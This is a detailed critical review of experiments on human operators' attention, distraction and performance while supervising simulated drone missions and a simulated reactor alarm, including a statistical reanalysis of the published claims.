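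This calculation is rough, because some spells were certainly longer (one participant slept for half an hour) and Hart's averages may leave out unanswered prompts. Still, people who are completely cut off from a screen for 44 percent of the time, in long stretches, don't usually respond to it within nine seconds. Many of the distracted spells must have been short, or the operators could still notice a prompt during them.

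The 44 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how long the mission went unsupervised. How often operators looked back, and the longest they went without looking, would better indicate the risk of missing something.

### Why not simply ask people?

The standard way to measure mind wandering is to interrupt people and ask what they were thinking about. At the rate Zhu and Lin used, a four-hour mission would be interrupted 80 to 120 times, while the quietest version of Hart's mission had about eight prompts to replan. Answering the questions would have become the main task, so the study would not have shown how operators behave when almost nothing happens.

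Asking people whether their minds are wandering can also change what they report. In *The Effects of Anticipating Metacognitive Judgments about Mind-Wandering* (2026), participants who could see when the next question would appear reported less mind wandering than those who could not. Researchers can instead let people report a lapse whenever they notice one. *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (2026) describes an experiment that used this method because interruptions would have disturbed people's natural viewing. But this method misses every lapse that a person doesn't notice, and people can't report lapses while they are asleep.

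Video covered Hart's sessions in full without interrupting anyone, although participants knew about the camera. It doesn't depend on participants' memory or honesty, and other researchers can recode the same recordings under different rules. Sensors tend to be less dependable over long sessions. Zhu and Lin had to exclude 15 of the 67 people they recruited because eye-tracking or physiological data were missing.

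Video doesn't show what operators are thinking about, but an experimenter could occasionally ask them. Hart's command centre already sent questions by chat, and the experimenter could use the same channel to ask what the operator had just been thinking about. One question every half hour, at an unpredictable moment, would produce eight answers per person and 240 from a group of 30. Eight answers would be too few to describe any one operator's afternoon, but 240 would be enough for a rough estimate of how often people who seemed to be watching the mission were thinking about something else.

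## What predicted missed targets and mission scores

Participants in the four-hour mission were distracted 44 percent of the time on average, but some still did very well. Hart looked for factors that might predict a participant's score, such as attention, utilization or video game experience. She measured attention and utilization during the same four hours as the score, so "predict" means only that two measurements tended to go together, not that anyone identified poor performers in advance.

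### What operators missed

Over a third of participants destroyed both hostile targets, and five destroyed neither, though those five had probably found some targets. If the scoring formula reconstructed earlier is right, everyone with a score found at least two of the four targets, because finding only one would give a finding score of at least 3, and the worst score in the data is 1.3. The destruction score doesn't show whether someone who found targets but destroyed none had found only harmless ones, mislabeled a hostile one, or failed to accept a schedule that sent the armed helicopter.

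Operators could also lose a target after finding it. Hart counted a target as lost if the vehicles couldn't find it again at its last known position or where its last known speed and direction should have taken it. Participants lost an average of 0.93 targets, with a range of zero to four. Most losses were probably temporary, since the average tracking percentage was 97 and an appendix labels this measure "Lost & Found". Losing one of four targets halfway through the available time and never recovering it would have lowered an operator's tracking percentage by about 12 points.

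Participants answered 89 percent of the command centre's questions correctly but placed only 73 percent of the search tasks it requested in the right spot, and the least accurate participant placed only 25 percent correctly. They took about 20 seconds on average to respond to either kind of message. The overall performance score did not include these accuracy and response-time measures.

That omission matters because participants with better destruction scores tended to be slower (p = 0.046) and less accurate (p = 0.035) when the command centre asked for a search. Hart suggests that they were concentrating so hard on destroying a target that they neglected the requests. But there were only two hostile targets in four hours, and approving a shot takes seconds. These participants may instead have been following their own search plans. The results may also be due to chance, since Hart tested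 dozens of correlations and a few would have p-values below 0.05 even if nothing were related.

### Directed attention and the score

Hart divided participants into three groups according to their destruction scores, which roughly separates those who destroyed two, one and no hostile targets:

| Destruction performance | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 38 percent | 21 percent | 41 percent |
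| Medium | 34 percent | 21 percent | 45 percent |
| Low | 24 percent | 20 percent | 56 percent |

The worst-performing group was the most distracted, but it was also very small. If it contained the five people who destroyed nothing, and the best-performing group contained about eleven, the 15-point gap in distraction between them has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

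Hart found a rank correlation of 0.372 (p = 0.056) between directed attention and overall performance. A rank correlation compares people's order on two measures, instead of dividing them into three groups. In a sample of 30, the same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.043. Her p-value fits a sample of 27, the number of participants her appendix lists with an overall score. She doesn't explain why the other three are missing, and their results could have put the p-value on either side of 0.05.

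The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.372 runs from −0.02 to 0.67, so the relationship could be strong or there could be none. This range is more informative than the p-value. It is calculated by converting 0.372 to 0.39 with Fisher's transformation, a standard method, then adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back. The standard error is about 0.21 for a rank correlation among 27 people. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because participants sat in groups of three and affected one another's behaviour.

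### The three regressions

Operators who watched the mission more also tended to do more on the interface (a correlation of 0.434), so a simple correlation can't show which of the two went with a good score. Hart therefore used regression, which fits an equation to several measurements at once, and produced one equation for each part of the mission:

finding score = 0.906 − 4.282u

tracking percentage = 0.998 − 0.637u + 0.131d

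destruction score = 1.177 − 9.055u + 0.518g

Here u is total utilization and d is directed attention. Both are written as fractions, as is the tracking percentage, so 11.4 percent becomes 0.114. The variable g is 1 for a non-gamer and 2 for a gamer. (Using 0 and 1 would give an average destruction score of about 0.32, but the real average was 0.88.) Lower scores for finding and destruction are better, so the minus signs in those equations mean that busier operators did better.

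For an operator with average utilization, the predicted finding score is 0.906 − 4.282 × 0.114 = 0.42. The same method gives the other predictions here, for an average operator who isn't a gamer and for the winner, who wasn't one either:

| | Average operator | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 11.4 percent | 15.2 percent |
| Directed attention | 34 percent | 75 percent |
| Predicted finding score | 0.42 | 0.26 |
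| Predicted tracking | 97 percent | 100 percent |
| Predicted destruction score | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Predicted overall score | 1.74 | 0.89 |

The winner's overall score was 0.23, much better than predicted. The equations predict almost the same score for the runner-up as for her, because he was also a non-gamer with 15 percent utilization, although he was distracted three times as much. Directed attention appears only in the tracking equation, and the overall score does not include tracking. Once utilization is in the equation, time spent watching does not detectably improve predictions of who found or destroyed targets.

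Watching may still have been useful. An operator who watches the map may notice an unsearched area and send a vehicle there, and the benefit would then be measured as utilization. But watching without acting doesn't seem to have helped people find or destroy targets.

Utilization had the opposite relationship with tracking. An operator who was busy 15.2 percent of the time would be expected to have a tracking percentage 2.4 points lower than one who was busy 11.4 percent of the time. Hart explains that the planner tracked targets best without interruptions, which delayed its assignments. Busier operators also found targets sooner, which could have lowered their tracking percentage by giving the boat and the two unarmed aircraft, which did all the tracking, more targets to follow for longer. Her equation doesn't include the number of targets found, so it can't separate this effect from that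 of interruptions.

Directed attention and low utilization were about equally important in predicting tracking. People typically differed by 15 percentage points in directed attention, which changes predicted tracking by 2.0 points, and by 3.4 percentage points in utilization, which changes it by 2.1. Hart's appendix also gives them standardized coefficients of the same size. Hart writes that directed attention improved tracking less than a fifth as much as low utilization did, but she compares one percentage point of each, and people differed far more in directed attention.

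### How far to trust the equations

The equations account for 25 percent of the variation in finding scores, 19 percent in tracking scores and 33 percent in destruction scores. These figures are probably too high, because Hart used the same small group of people to choose the predictors and measure how well they worked.

She chose the predictors by backward selection. The software started with four candidates (utilization, directed attention, divided attention and gaming), then repeatedly removed the one that contributed least and refitted the equation until only the useful ones remained. For destruction, neither utilization (p = 0.054) nor gaming (p = 0.076) reached the usual threshold with all four candidates in the equation. Removing the two attention measures lowered these p-values to 0.015 and 0.038, although the estimated effect of gaming barely changed, from 0.491 to 0.518. The final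 p-values are not adjusted for this selection, so they make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The link between utilization and finding targets is better supported, because its p-value stayed at 0.007 or 0.008 at every step. The tracking equation is the weakest of the three. Its two predictors have p-values of 0.048 and 0.049, and most tracking percentages were close to 100, which makes p-values from an ordinary regression unreliable. Destruction scores were also clustered, and both measures failed Hart's own tests for a normal distribution.

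### Whether activity led to success

The short-sighted planner relied on operators to mark neglected areas and accept new schedules, so it makes sense that activity would help them find targets.

But finding a target also creates activity, because the operator has to identify it and approve a shot if it is hostile. This required work can't explain much of the relationship, since participants' required utilization typically differed by only half a percentage point. Finding a target also makes optional work possible. Participants went back to change a target's label or priority an average of four times, which they could do only after finding one, and those who did it more had higher total utilization. They could also keep opening the schedule to check that the helicopter was on its way. Extra replans were associated with better destruction scores (p = 0.025), but the replanning could have led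 to the kill, or the hunt could have led to the replanning.

The prize is a third possible explanation, since people who badly wanted to win may have both clicked more and thought harder about where to search. The simulator's log could help separate these explanations. If activity helps, operators who do more before they find their first target should find it sooner. A new experiment could go further by limiting how often half the participants may replan. Hart reports only totals for the whole mission and, based on them, recommends keeping operators interacting with the system.

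Reaction times raise the same problem. Participants with more required utilization took longer to respond to requested searches (a correlation of 0.439) and to chat questions (0.502). Hart connects this with a theory that people's capacity for attention shrinks when they have too little to do. But that theory predicts the slowest responses from people with the least required work, and she found the reverse. The correlations may come from how she measured utilization. Time spent reading and answering messages counted as required work, so slow readers would have higher utilization.

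### The gaming result

Hart classed the ten participants who played video games at least weekly as gamers. Only three played more than once a week, and nobody played daily. The equation predicts a destruction score 0.518 worse for a gamer than for a non-gamer at the same level of utilization. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 1.0, or from almost no difference to the difference between destroying both targets and destroying one.

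She concludes that gamers suit these missions poorly because games have conditioned them to need constant stimulation, but she did not measure that need. If gamers had failed because they got bored and looked elsewhere, their attention should help to explain their scores, but directed attention contributed almost nothing to the destruction equation (p = 0.75). Gaming also had no significant relationship with finding targets. There were only ten gamers, with two hostile targets each, so a few unlucky missions could have produced the whole effect. Gamers made up 33 percent of the sample and 25 percent of the best performers (two of eight).

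### The eight best operators

Hart looked more closely at the eight participants whose overall scores were at least one standard deviation better than average:

| Rank | Overall score | Utilization | Distracted | Directed | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 15 percent | 12 percent | 75 percent | 13 percent |
| 2 | 0.28 | 15 percent | 37 percent | 45 percent | 18 percent |
| 3 | 0.31 | 16 percent | 23 percent | 51 percent | 26 percent |
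| 4 | 0.41 | 7 percent | 43 percent | 31 percent | 26 percent |
| 5 | 0.46 | 13 percent | 35 percent | 56 percent | 9 percent |
| 6 | 0.51 | 12 percent | 70 percent | 21 percent | 9 percent |
| 7 | 0.51 | 9 percent | 69 percent | 17 percent | 15 percent |
| 8 | 0.59 | 17 percent | 36 percent | 41 percent | 23 percent |

These eight were distracted 41 percent of the time on average, which implies about 45 percent for everyone else. The two groups differed more in directed attention, which averaged 42 percent of the time for these eight and about 31 percent for the others.

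Four of the top eight were women, in a sample of 11 women and 19 men, and Hart suggests further research into whether women are better at staying alert. If sex made no difference, at least four of the eight would still be women about 31 percent of the time, so this is very weak evidence. The evidence for military experience is a little stronger. Six of the eight had it, compared with 13 of the 30 participants, and chance would produce six or more just under 5 percent of the time. But Hart compared the top eight on many characteristics, including age, sleep, health, gaming and comfort with computers, so it would not be surprising if one stood out by chance.

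The winner was a 19-year-old student with no military experience who said she was only somewhat comfortable with computer programs. Her room was silent, she hardly spoke, and one of the people beside her slept for nearly half an hour. She and the third-placed participant, also a woman, were the only two of the eight participants who reported feeling busy. Participants' judgements of their own performance did not match their ranks well. The winner rated her confidence at three out of five, while the only participant to call their own performance excellent came seventh, after being distracted for 69 percent of the mission.

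### The debate and the switching hypothesis

The runner-up, a 28-year-old man with military experience, spent about two hours in an intense political debate with another participant, often with his back to the screen. During the debate he turned to his mission about 42 times an hour on average. The third person in the room, who stayed out of the debate, came eighth.

The woman who had started the debate wasn't among the top eight. According to Hart, whenever the runner-up turned to his screen, she looked at a project on her laptop instead of her own mission. Both had the same conversation, but the runner-up used the pauses to check the map and did far better. This is the best evidence for Hart's idea that distraction does little harm if the operator keeps switching back. Mastracchio and colleagues likewise conclude that operators can manage distraction effectively by switching their attention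 efficiently.

This is still a comparison of two people, and Hart noticed it after she knew their scores. She also credits effective switching for the success of three other top performers, ranked fourth, sixth and seventh, who had below-average directed attention. But she gives a switching rate only for the runner-up, so the main evidence that the other three switched well is their good scores. Some of the worst performers may have looked back just as often.

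Hart found that three of the eight top performers had below-average directed attention, but their success needs no special explanation. If directed attention helps exactly as much as the correlation of 0.37 suggests, switching makes no difference, and everything else is luck or unrelated skill, then with normally distributed scores we would expect 2.6 such people in a top group of eight.

Short absences also did little harm to the mission score. If a hostile target appears with two hours left and the operator responds 86 seconds later than necessary, the delay adds about 0.01 to an overall score that runs from 0 to 8, under the reconstructed formula. Failing to destroy the target adds about 2. When a vehicle takes almost an hour to cross the map, an operator who looks back every minute or two does almost no worse than one who watches constantly. The same habit could be disastrous if a drone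 needed help within ten seconds. *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, a later MIT doctoral thesis, found that reduced attention did more damage when the task was difficult.

Hart also suggests a stronger version of the switching hypothesis, in which distraction helps by keeping the operator alert. This is plausible, since a telephone call restored vigilance in Mackworth's experiments, but testing it requires a comparison group without distractions. All of Hart's participants had phones, snacks and company, so we can't tell whether the debate helped the runner-up stay awake or kept him from winning.

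A researcher could better test the weaker version, that switching attention back to the mission matters, by using the coders' notes to count how often each participant did so. If switching matters, participants who looked back more often should have better scores than others who were distracted for the same total time. Mkrtchyan and colleagues later used sound alerts to prompt people to switch and found no overall benefit.

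### How the result was reported

Hart's thesis and the later journal article differ on several points. In the article's abstract, Mastracchio and colleagues describe participants as distracted for "almost half of the time", which fits the 44 percent average better than Hart's claim that they were distracted for a majority of it. Their description of the best operators is less reliable. They put the runner-up's distraction at almost one-third instead of 37 percent, and they state that four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time, but the thesis table shows three.

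The abstract's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If the runner-up was distracted for slightly less than a third of the time, the other four, including the winner, must all have been distracted for more than a third. But Hart recorded the winner as distracted for 12 percent of the time, and Mkrtchyan and colleagues give 10 percent. The researchers may have recoded some of the video between the thesis and the article, but the two figures would still conflict as long as the winner was coded as highly focused.

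Mastracchio and colleagues describe the runner-up as only 1 percent worse than the winner. The two scores differed by 0.05, or 0.6 percent of the eight-point scale, so the 1 percent figure is reasonable if read as a share of the whole scale. It isn't possible to tell from the thesis what the article means by reaction times that "generally decreased", because the thesis gives only averages for the full four hours.

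MIT News went further than either document, reporting that operators "were less bored, and performed better, with a little distraction". The experiment couldn't have found this, because the researchers didn't assign participants to different levels of distraction, and the surveys in Hart's thesis had no question about how bored participants were. If attention and scores were related at all across the group, people who directed more attention to the mission tended to score better.

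The article also replaced the runner-up with several "next-best performers" who were distracted 30 percent of the time. In Hart's table, the participants ranked second to fifth were distracted 37, 23, 43 and 35 percent of the time. MIT News adds that participants in the same experiment filled out a personality survey, but Hart only suggests adding a psychological profile if the experiment were repeated. Mkrtchyan and colleagues did use such a survey, so the article may have combined the two experiments.

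Mkrtchyan and colleagues, who worked in the same lab, summarised Hart's findings with a different emphasis, writing that operators with low vigilance performed worse and that distraction was "not necessarily detrimental" if people managed it properly. Their summary is closer to her data, but the evidence that people can manage distraction properly comes mainly from one man, whose distraction was a political debate.

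## Scheduled sound alerts as a remedy

The runner-up in Hart's experiment, who nearly won, kept looking back at his mission during a two-hour political debate. Mkrtchyan and colleagues wanted to know whether other operators would do better if a sound prompted them to look back too. They saw a lack of earlier work on improving performance in jobs with little to do by changing the system's design. They ran a new four-hour mission on the same simulator and played chimes through the operators' headphones on a schedule.

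### From one man's habit to a schedule

Hart distinguished two ways people kept their attention on the mission. Endogenous attention takes effort, which people make because they think the task is important. Exogenous attention is an automatic reaction to something outside, such as a sudden noise. The runner-up decided for himself when to look at the map. A chime might prompt people without his habit to do the same, but it can't be timed as well, because he could wait for a pause in the conversation.

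Each alert was two pairs of doorbell-like chimes and lasted just over three seconds. The frequency of alerts rose and fell smoothly over the session, following a sinusoidal formula. In an invented example, alerts might come every minute at the peak, slow to one every five minutes, and then become frequent again. Mkrtchyan and colleagues fixed the schedule in advance, so it did not depend on what the operator was doing or what was happening in the mission.

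It isn't obvious why the alerts should have come in waves. The runner-up looked at his mission about 42 times an hour on average, but Hart doesn't describe that rate as rising and falling. When Mkrtchyan and colleagues call his strategy "cyclical", they may only mean that he kept going back and forth. A steady prompt every minute and a half would have copied him more directly. Mkrtchyan and colleagues also compared the waves only with no scheduled alerts, so even a clear benefit wouldn't have shown whether the changing frequency mattered.

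The later paper reports that the runner-up was directed for 37 percent of the time and distracted for 45 percent. Hart's table gives the reverse, and in her text she writes that he was directed for 45 percent of the time and distracted for nearly 40 percent. The error is therefore almost certainly in the later paper.

The runner-up was less distracted than Hart's average participant, and he gave the mission his undivided attention for 11 percentage points more of the time. The swapped figures make him seem about as distracted as average, so his result looks more surprising than it was and seems to be due to switching well. The case for imitating his switching was therefore weaker than Mkrtchyan and colleagues thought. The error needn't have affected the chimes, because the share of time someone spends distracted doesn't determine how often they look back.

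### Nine students, two sessions each

The participants were seven men and two women, all MIT students aged 18 to 24. Each completed one session with the alerts and one without, on different days. This design compares people with themselves, so differences in skill between participants matter much less than in Hart's experiment. Mkrtchyan and colleagues randomized and counterbalanced the order of the sessions to keep practice from favouring either condition. The balance can't have been exact, because nine people don't divide evenly between two orders.

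| | Hart | Mkrtchyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with usable data | 30 | 9 |
| Four-hour sessions per person | 1 | 2 |
| Pay per session | $125 | $200 |
| Targets | 4, of which 2 hostile | 6, of which 3 hostile |
| Cameras | One for all three operators | One for each operator and one for the room |

Participants again sat in groups of three with snacks, books and laptops. They could use their phones for data but not for calls. All had to wear wireless headphones, which let them hear the interface while walking around the room.

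Operators wore headphones, so if the interface still played a tone for each new message, as in Hart's version, they could hear when the mission required their attention even in the session without alerts. In that case, the experiment tested the effect of adding chimes that carried no information about the mission.

### What the alerts changed

Mkrtchyan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two conditions in utilization, attention or the combined score for finding and destroying targets. Scores were somewhat lower with the alerts. The researchers think this is most likely because participants were already watching the interface most of the time and had little need for prompts. That would explain why the alerts didn't help, but not why scores were lower. Chance is a simpler explanation for the lower scores, because a three-second chime is unlikely to have done much damage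 in a mission where a minute's delay usually makes almost no difference.

Nine people are too few to rule out a useful benefit. A standard paired test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the average change were at least slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, the test would fail to detect it about three times out of four.

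Alerts also could do little to improve scores that were already close to the maximum. In the 2011 master's thesis *Modeling operator performance in low task load supervisory domains*, which also used the experiment to test a computer model of operators, Mkrtchyan calls the participants "exceptional performers" because most of them had very high scores.

Some participants found the alerts confusing because they couldn't see why they were being told to pay attention when they had already been using the system for some time. This must have happened often, since participants spent 64 percent of the time in directed attention, doing nothing but watching or using the interface, and only 12 percent distracted. If the alerts arrived regardless of what people were doing, only about one in eight would have reached someone who was distracted. Among Hart's participants, the same schedule would have reached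 someone distracted 44 percent of the time.

The attention result is also less informative than it seems, because Mkrtchyan and colleagues compared the total share of time in each attention state, while the alerts were designed to help people switch between states more effectively. An operator who looked back at the mission twice as often, for half as long each time, would have the same totals. A more direct test would use the video to check whether distracted operators turned back to the mission more often in the few seconds after a chime than when there was no chime.

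### The most distracted participant

Mkrtchyan and colleagues also checked whether each participant spent more time attending to the interface, with either directed or divided attention, when alerts were more frequent. The correlation was positive and significant for only one man. In the session with alerts, he spent 40 percent of his time in directed attention, the least of the nine participants, 29 percent in divided attention and 31 percent distracted. The researchers concluded that the alerts had led him to switch his attention in a more cyclical pattern and had improved his performance compared with the average.

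The claim about his performance depends on an odd comparison. He scored above the group average in the session with alerts and below it in the session without them, but his own score was lower with the alerts. All of this can be true only if the group's average fell by more than his score did. The numbers below are invented, but their order matches his results (higher scores are better in this experiment):

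| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Most distracted participant | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Group average | 1.3 | 1.7 |

He moved from below average to above average even though his scores fell, because the others' scores fell further. At most, the alerts may have harmed him less than they harmed the others, and even that is doubtful because the fall in the group's average wasn't significant.

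His session with alerts was also his first, so a lack of practice could have hidden some benefit. But Mkrtchyan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between first and second sessions, so there is little sign that practice mattered. He scored below average without alerts and above average with them, but about a quarter of people would do the same if their scores on the two days were unrelated.

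The correlation with his attention is slightly better evidence, because it concerns what the alerts were meant to do, but it is still one significant result from nine tests. If the alerts had no effect on anyone, the chance of at least one significant positive correlation would be about 20 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because attention tends to drift slowly over a session, the number of alerts also changed slowly, and two slowly changing quantities can easily correlate by chance. One way to check would be to compare the alert schedule with his attention in the session that had no alerts. If his attention rose and fell at the same times in that session, the alerts didn't cause the pattern.

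Mkrtchyan and colleagues, using the reversed figures, also thought his attention closely matched the runner-up's. The match is no worse with the correct figures. He was directed for 5 percentage points less of the time than the runner-up and distracted for 6 points less. With the reversed figures, the gaps were 3 and 14 points.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues admit in their paper's conclusions that they could not show the alerts to have positive effects. They add that the most distracted participant "performed better than average", but do not repeat that this was true only in the session with alerts. In the abstract, they say that alerts can be useful for operators who are distracted for a considerable time. Mkrtchyan is more cautious in the abstract of the earlier thesis, concluding only that the alerts are not useful for people who have no difficulty sustaining attention, and proposing a further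 study with a more diverse group.

### Why these operators paid so much attention

Participants in the alert experiment were far more attentive than Hart's, with or without the chimes:

| | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | 34 percent | 22 percent | 44 percent |
| Mkrtchyan and colleagues, both sessions | 64 percent | 24 percent | 12 percent |
| First session | 70 percent | 21 percent | 9 percent |
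| Second session | 58 percent | 27 percent | 15 percent |

(The figures for the first session can be calculated from the other two rows.) The gap is even wider in the first session, which is the fairer comparison because Hart's participants had only one session.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 30-point difference in directed attention. The difference is about five standard errors if every participant behaved independently. Participants sat in groups of three and could influence one another, but even if each group had behaved like a single person, the difference would still be about three standard errors.

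Differences in how the studies coded behavior could explain much of the gap in distraction, because Mkrtchyan and colleagues didn't count people as distracted if they were in a position to see the interface. If this rule had moved all of the reading, phone use and browsing in Hart's experiment (29 percent of the time) into divided attention, her distraction figure would have fallen from 44 to 15 percent, close to the 12 percent in the later study. The actual drop would probably have been smaller, because some of those people were probably turned away from the screen or working on laptops.

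The same change would leave directed attention at 34 percent, so something else must explain why it was so much higher in the later experiment. If the later coders ignored all the yawning, fidgeting and eating that Hart classed as divided attention (17 percent of the time), coding her data their way would raise directed attention to at most 51 percent, still well below 64 percent and further below the first session's 70 percent. Different coding can therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

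The participants also had more to gain. They earned 60 percent more per session than Hart's, and the same $250 prize went to the best of nine people instead of the best of 39, which raised its expected value for someone with an average chance of winning from about $6 to about $28. Everyone in the later study had also agreed to spend two half-days supervising simulated drones, which may have put off people who get restless easily. On average, the nine had low scores for boredom proneness.

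Hart's participants may have watched less because they had all practised on the faster missions beforehand and knew the system better. In the alert experiment, directed attention fell by 12 points between the first and second sessions, and several participants attributed the drop to knowing the interface better. Familiarity could explain some of the 36-point gap, though perhaps not most of it.

The equipment may have contributed too. A camera aimed at each operator is harder to forget than one camera for the whole room, and people wearing headphones may talk to each other less. Hart's participants spent 9 percent of their time turned away from the screen, talking. All these conditions changed at once, so the two experiments can't show how much each one mattered. They do show that distraction in quiet four-hour missions doesn't always average 44 percent.

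### Alerting the right people at the right time

Mkrtchyan and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with people who have difficulty sustaining attention. If researchers picked the people who were most distracted in one session, those people would probably be less distracted in the next one even without alerts, because an unusually high level of distraction is partly due to chance. Half of them would therefore have to do the later session without alerts for comparison.

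They also suggest basing alerts on the operator's interactions with the system or on mission events instead of a fixed schedule. The simulator already logs every action. Hart's participants performed an optional replan or search task about every 40 seconds on average, so five minutes without input would usually mean that someone had stopped working. The chimes confused people by interrupting them when they were busy, which an alert triggered by inactivity would rarely do. Such an alert would still interrupt someone who was watching carefully without clicking.

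Hart proposed a different remedy, having the automation return tasks to the operator when workload is low. Cummings similarly told MIT News that occasional busywork or distraction might help keep operators engaged. Unlike a chime, a task gives the operator something to do, but participants in both experiments were already creating far more work for themselves than the mission required.

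## Emergencies after hours of quiet

Chimes and extra tasks are most useful when something urgent could happen soon, but the OPS-USERS missions contained almost nothing urgent. In Hart's experiment, a delay of a minute or two barely affected the score, the workload never rose suddenly, and someone who missed one target could still do fairly well on the others.

Her participants also kept themselves busy while they waited, so we can learn little from her results about how an operator would handle an emergency after three hours with nothing to do. Hart proposed, as future work, a model of operators that accounts for both boredom and "spikes in workload".

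Two experiments connected with the same MIT laboratory came closer to this situation, though neither was a drone-search mission. In the first, students monitored a simulated nuclear reactor until an alarm appeared, half of them without phones, books or the internet. In the second, people defended against simulated missiles and had 100 seconds to respond.

### A reactor alarm

Thornburg, Peterse and Liu (2012), in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, studied how well people move from passive monitoring to responding to an emergency. Their 36 participants, 15 women and 21 men with an average age of 23, had no experience of nuclear power. After 10 to 15 minutes with training slides and a short break, each person monitored a reactor for four hours. Participants earned $200, with a $250 bonus for the best performance.

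The main display showed the reactor's four loops, with their pumps and valves, and an alarm panel at the top. A second monitor showed a spare loop on which participants could practise. Every 20 minutes a question appeared in a chat box on the main display, and every 30 minutes participants copied some readings onto the second monitor and rated their boredom, workload and fatigue. Nothing else happened until the alarm, when participants had to find the right procedure in a binder and follow it step by step. The researchers expected this to take about 20 minutes.

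The alarm came after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours. Half the participants worked in what Thornburg and colleagues call a sterile condition, with no access to anything unrelated to the task. The others could read, go online or use their own devices. Each combination of alarm time and condition had six participants. Participants sat in groups of three, but the researchers gave each member a different alarm so that they couldn't help one another.

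Before the experiment, Betz and Lucibella reported for the American Physical Society that Cummings, who directed the laboratory, expected the ban to backfire. She predicted that people in a sterile room would get distracted anyway and do worse than people who could amuse themselves. The laboratory was also planning a third condition, in which participants could play a video game about running a nuclear plant, but the published experiment had only the other two.

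The results went against her prediction:

| | Alarm after 1.5 hours | Alarm after 2.5 hours | Alarm after 3.5 hours | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractions banned | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 14 of 18 |
| Distractions allowed | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 8 of 18 |
| Both | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 22 of 36 |

The table counts the people who cleared the alarm before the session ended. (Thornburg and colleagues report percentages, and the two figures for the earliest alarm follow from the others by subtraction.)

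### How strong the case for a ban is

With distractions banned, 14 people cleared the alarm and 4 didn't (odds of 3.5 to 1). With distractions allowed, 8 did and 10 didn't (0.8 to 1). The odds ratio is about 4.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.03 to about 19, so the ban could have had anywhere from almost no effect to a very large one.

Thornburg and colleagues report a p-value of 0.046 for this comparison, using a test that relies on a large-sample approximation. Fisher's exact test, which instead counts all the ways 22 successes could fall among 36 people, gives about 0.09. Neither test accounts for when each person's alarm came. A similar exact test that compares only people whose alarms came at the same time gives about 0.05. The evidence for the ban is therefore borderline, because whether it meets the usual threshold depends on the choice of test.

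All three calculations treat the 36 participants as independent. The researchers don't say whether everyone in a room had to follow the same rule, but banning one person's phone while a neighbour watched films would have been awkward. If each room had a single rule, the experiment in effect compared six rooms with six others, and one talkative or sleepy group could have shifted the result.

Because each person faced one emergency, each four-hour session also yielded only one success or failure. If the true success rates were 78 and 44 percent, as in this sample, an experiment would need about 65 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With only 36, the researchers were somewhat lucky to reach significance, and small experiments that do so tend to overestimate the effect. However, the result contradicted the laboratory head's public prediction, so wishful thinking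 by the researchers is unlikely to explain it.

Among people who cleared the alarm, those banned from distractions also took less time, an average of 41 minutes against 68 (p = 0.059). This comparison is harder to interpret because it leaves out everyone who failed. Five of the eight successful people who were allowed distractions had the earliest alarm and could take up to two and a half hours, while only six of the 14 in the other group had that much time. This would make the group with distractions look slower than it was. But more of that group failed, and if those people were the slowest, leaving them out makes the group look faster.

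### Time on watch and time allowed

Success fell from 92 to 58 to 33 percent as the alarm came later, a trend Thornburg and colleagues found significant (p = 0.011). But every session ended after four hours, so people with the earliest alarm had 150 minutes to clear it, those in the middle group had 90, and those with the latest alarm had only 30. This difference in time could also explain the trend, so the result is not clear evidence that hours of quiet leave people less able to cope.

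Many people in the late group could have failed simply because the session ended 30 minutes after their alarm. The procedures were planned to take 20 minutes, but the 22 people who cleared their alarm took 51 minutes on average. The four in the late group who succeeded took at most 30 minutes, so the other 18 must have averaged at least about 56 minutes.

Thornburg and colleagues acknowledge that the limit probably biased the late group's results. They rely instead on the middle group, arguing that one more hour of monitoring was enough to reduce success. But the middle group also had an hour less to respond, and the difference between 11 and 7 successes out of 12 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15 in Fisher's test). They could have removed most of the problem by counting how many people in each group cleared the alarm within 30 minutes of its start, since everyone had at least that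 long.

Forgetting is another possible cause. Participants had 15 minutes of training on an unfamiliar machine, and those with the latest alarm had to remember that training for two hours longer than those with the earliest. Thornburg and colleagues suspect that the short training and the confusing language of the procedures made performance more variable. A licensed operator who has rehearsed the procedures for years would forget much less over an afternoon.

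The researchers also suggest that distractions do more harm the longer someone has been on watch. In the table, one more person out of six succeeded with the ban than without it at the earliest alarm, three more at the middle one and two more at the latest. The first gap could hardly have been large, because almost everyone succeeded, and the gap shrank again in the last group. Thornburg and colleagues found no significant difference between the two conditions at either of the later times, so the suggestion is based on the results of only a few people. Their recommendation of shorter shifts or frequent breaks is no better supported, because everyone in the experiment worked the full four hours without a break.

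### What the ban changed

The video can be used to check whether the ban worked by keeping people's attention on the reactor. The researchers classified attention by where participants were looking, using much the same three states as Hart. On average, participants spent 49 percent of the time in directed attention, 7 percent in divided attention and 44 percent distracted. The distracted share is the same as in Hart's drone mission, even though half of these participants had no phone, book or browser.

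People without their own entertainment often looked at other parts of the laboratory. The only significant difference between the two conditions was in divided attention, which was higher when distractions were allowed (p = 0.008). Since divided attention averaged 7 percent across both groups, the gap can't have been more than about 14 percentage points. Banning distractions may have reduced distracted time by an amount too small for this experiment to detect. But it clearly didn't make bored students watch steadily, so Cummings was right about one part of her prediction.

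A ban could help in several ways without making people watch more. Someone gazing around a room can break off more easily than someone in the middle of a film or a text conversation. A phone within reach can also distract the operator after the alarm, while they work through a confusing procedure. And people with nothing else to do may have practised on the spare loop or read the binder, which would have prepared them very well for the emergency. The video coders would not have counted that time as directed attention, because the practice loop was on the second monitor and the binder wasn't on a screen.

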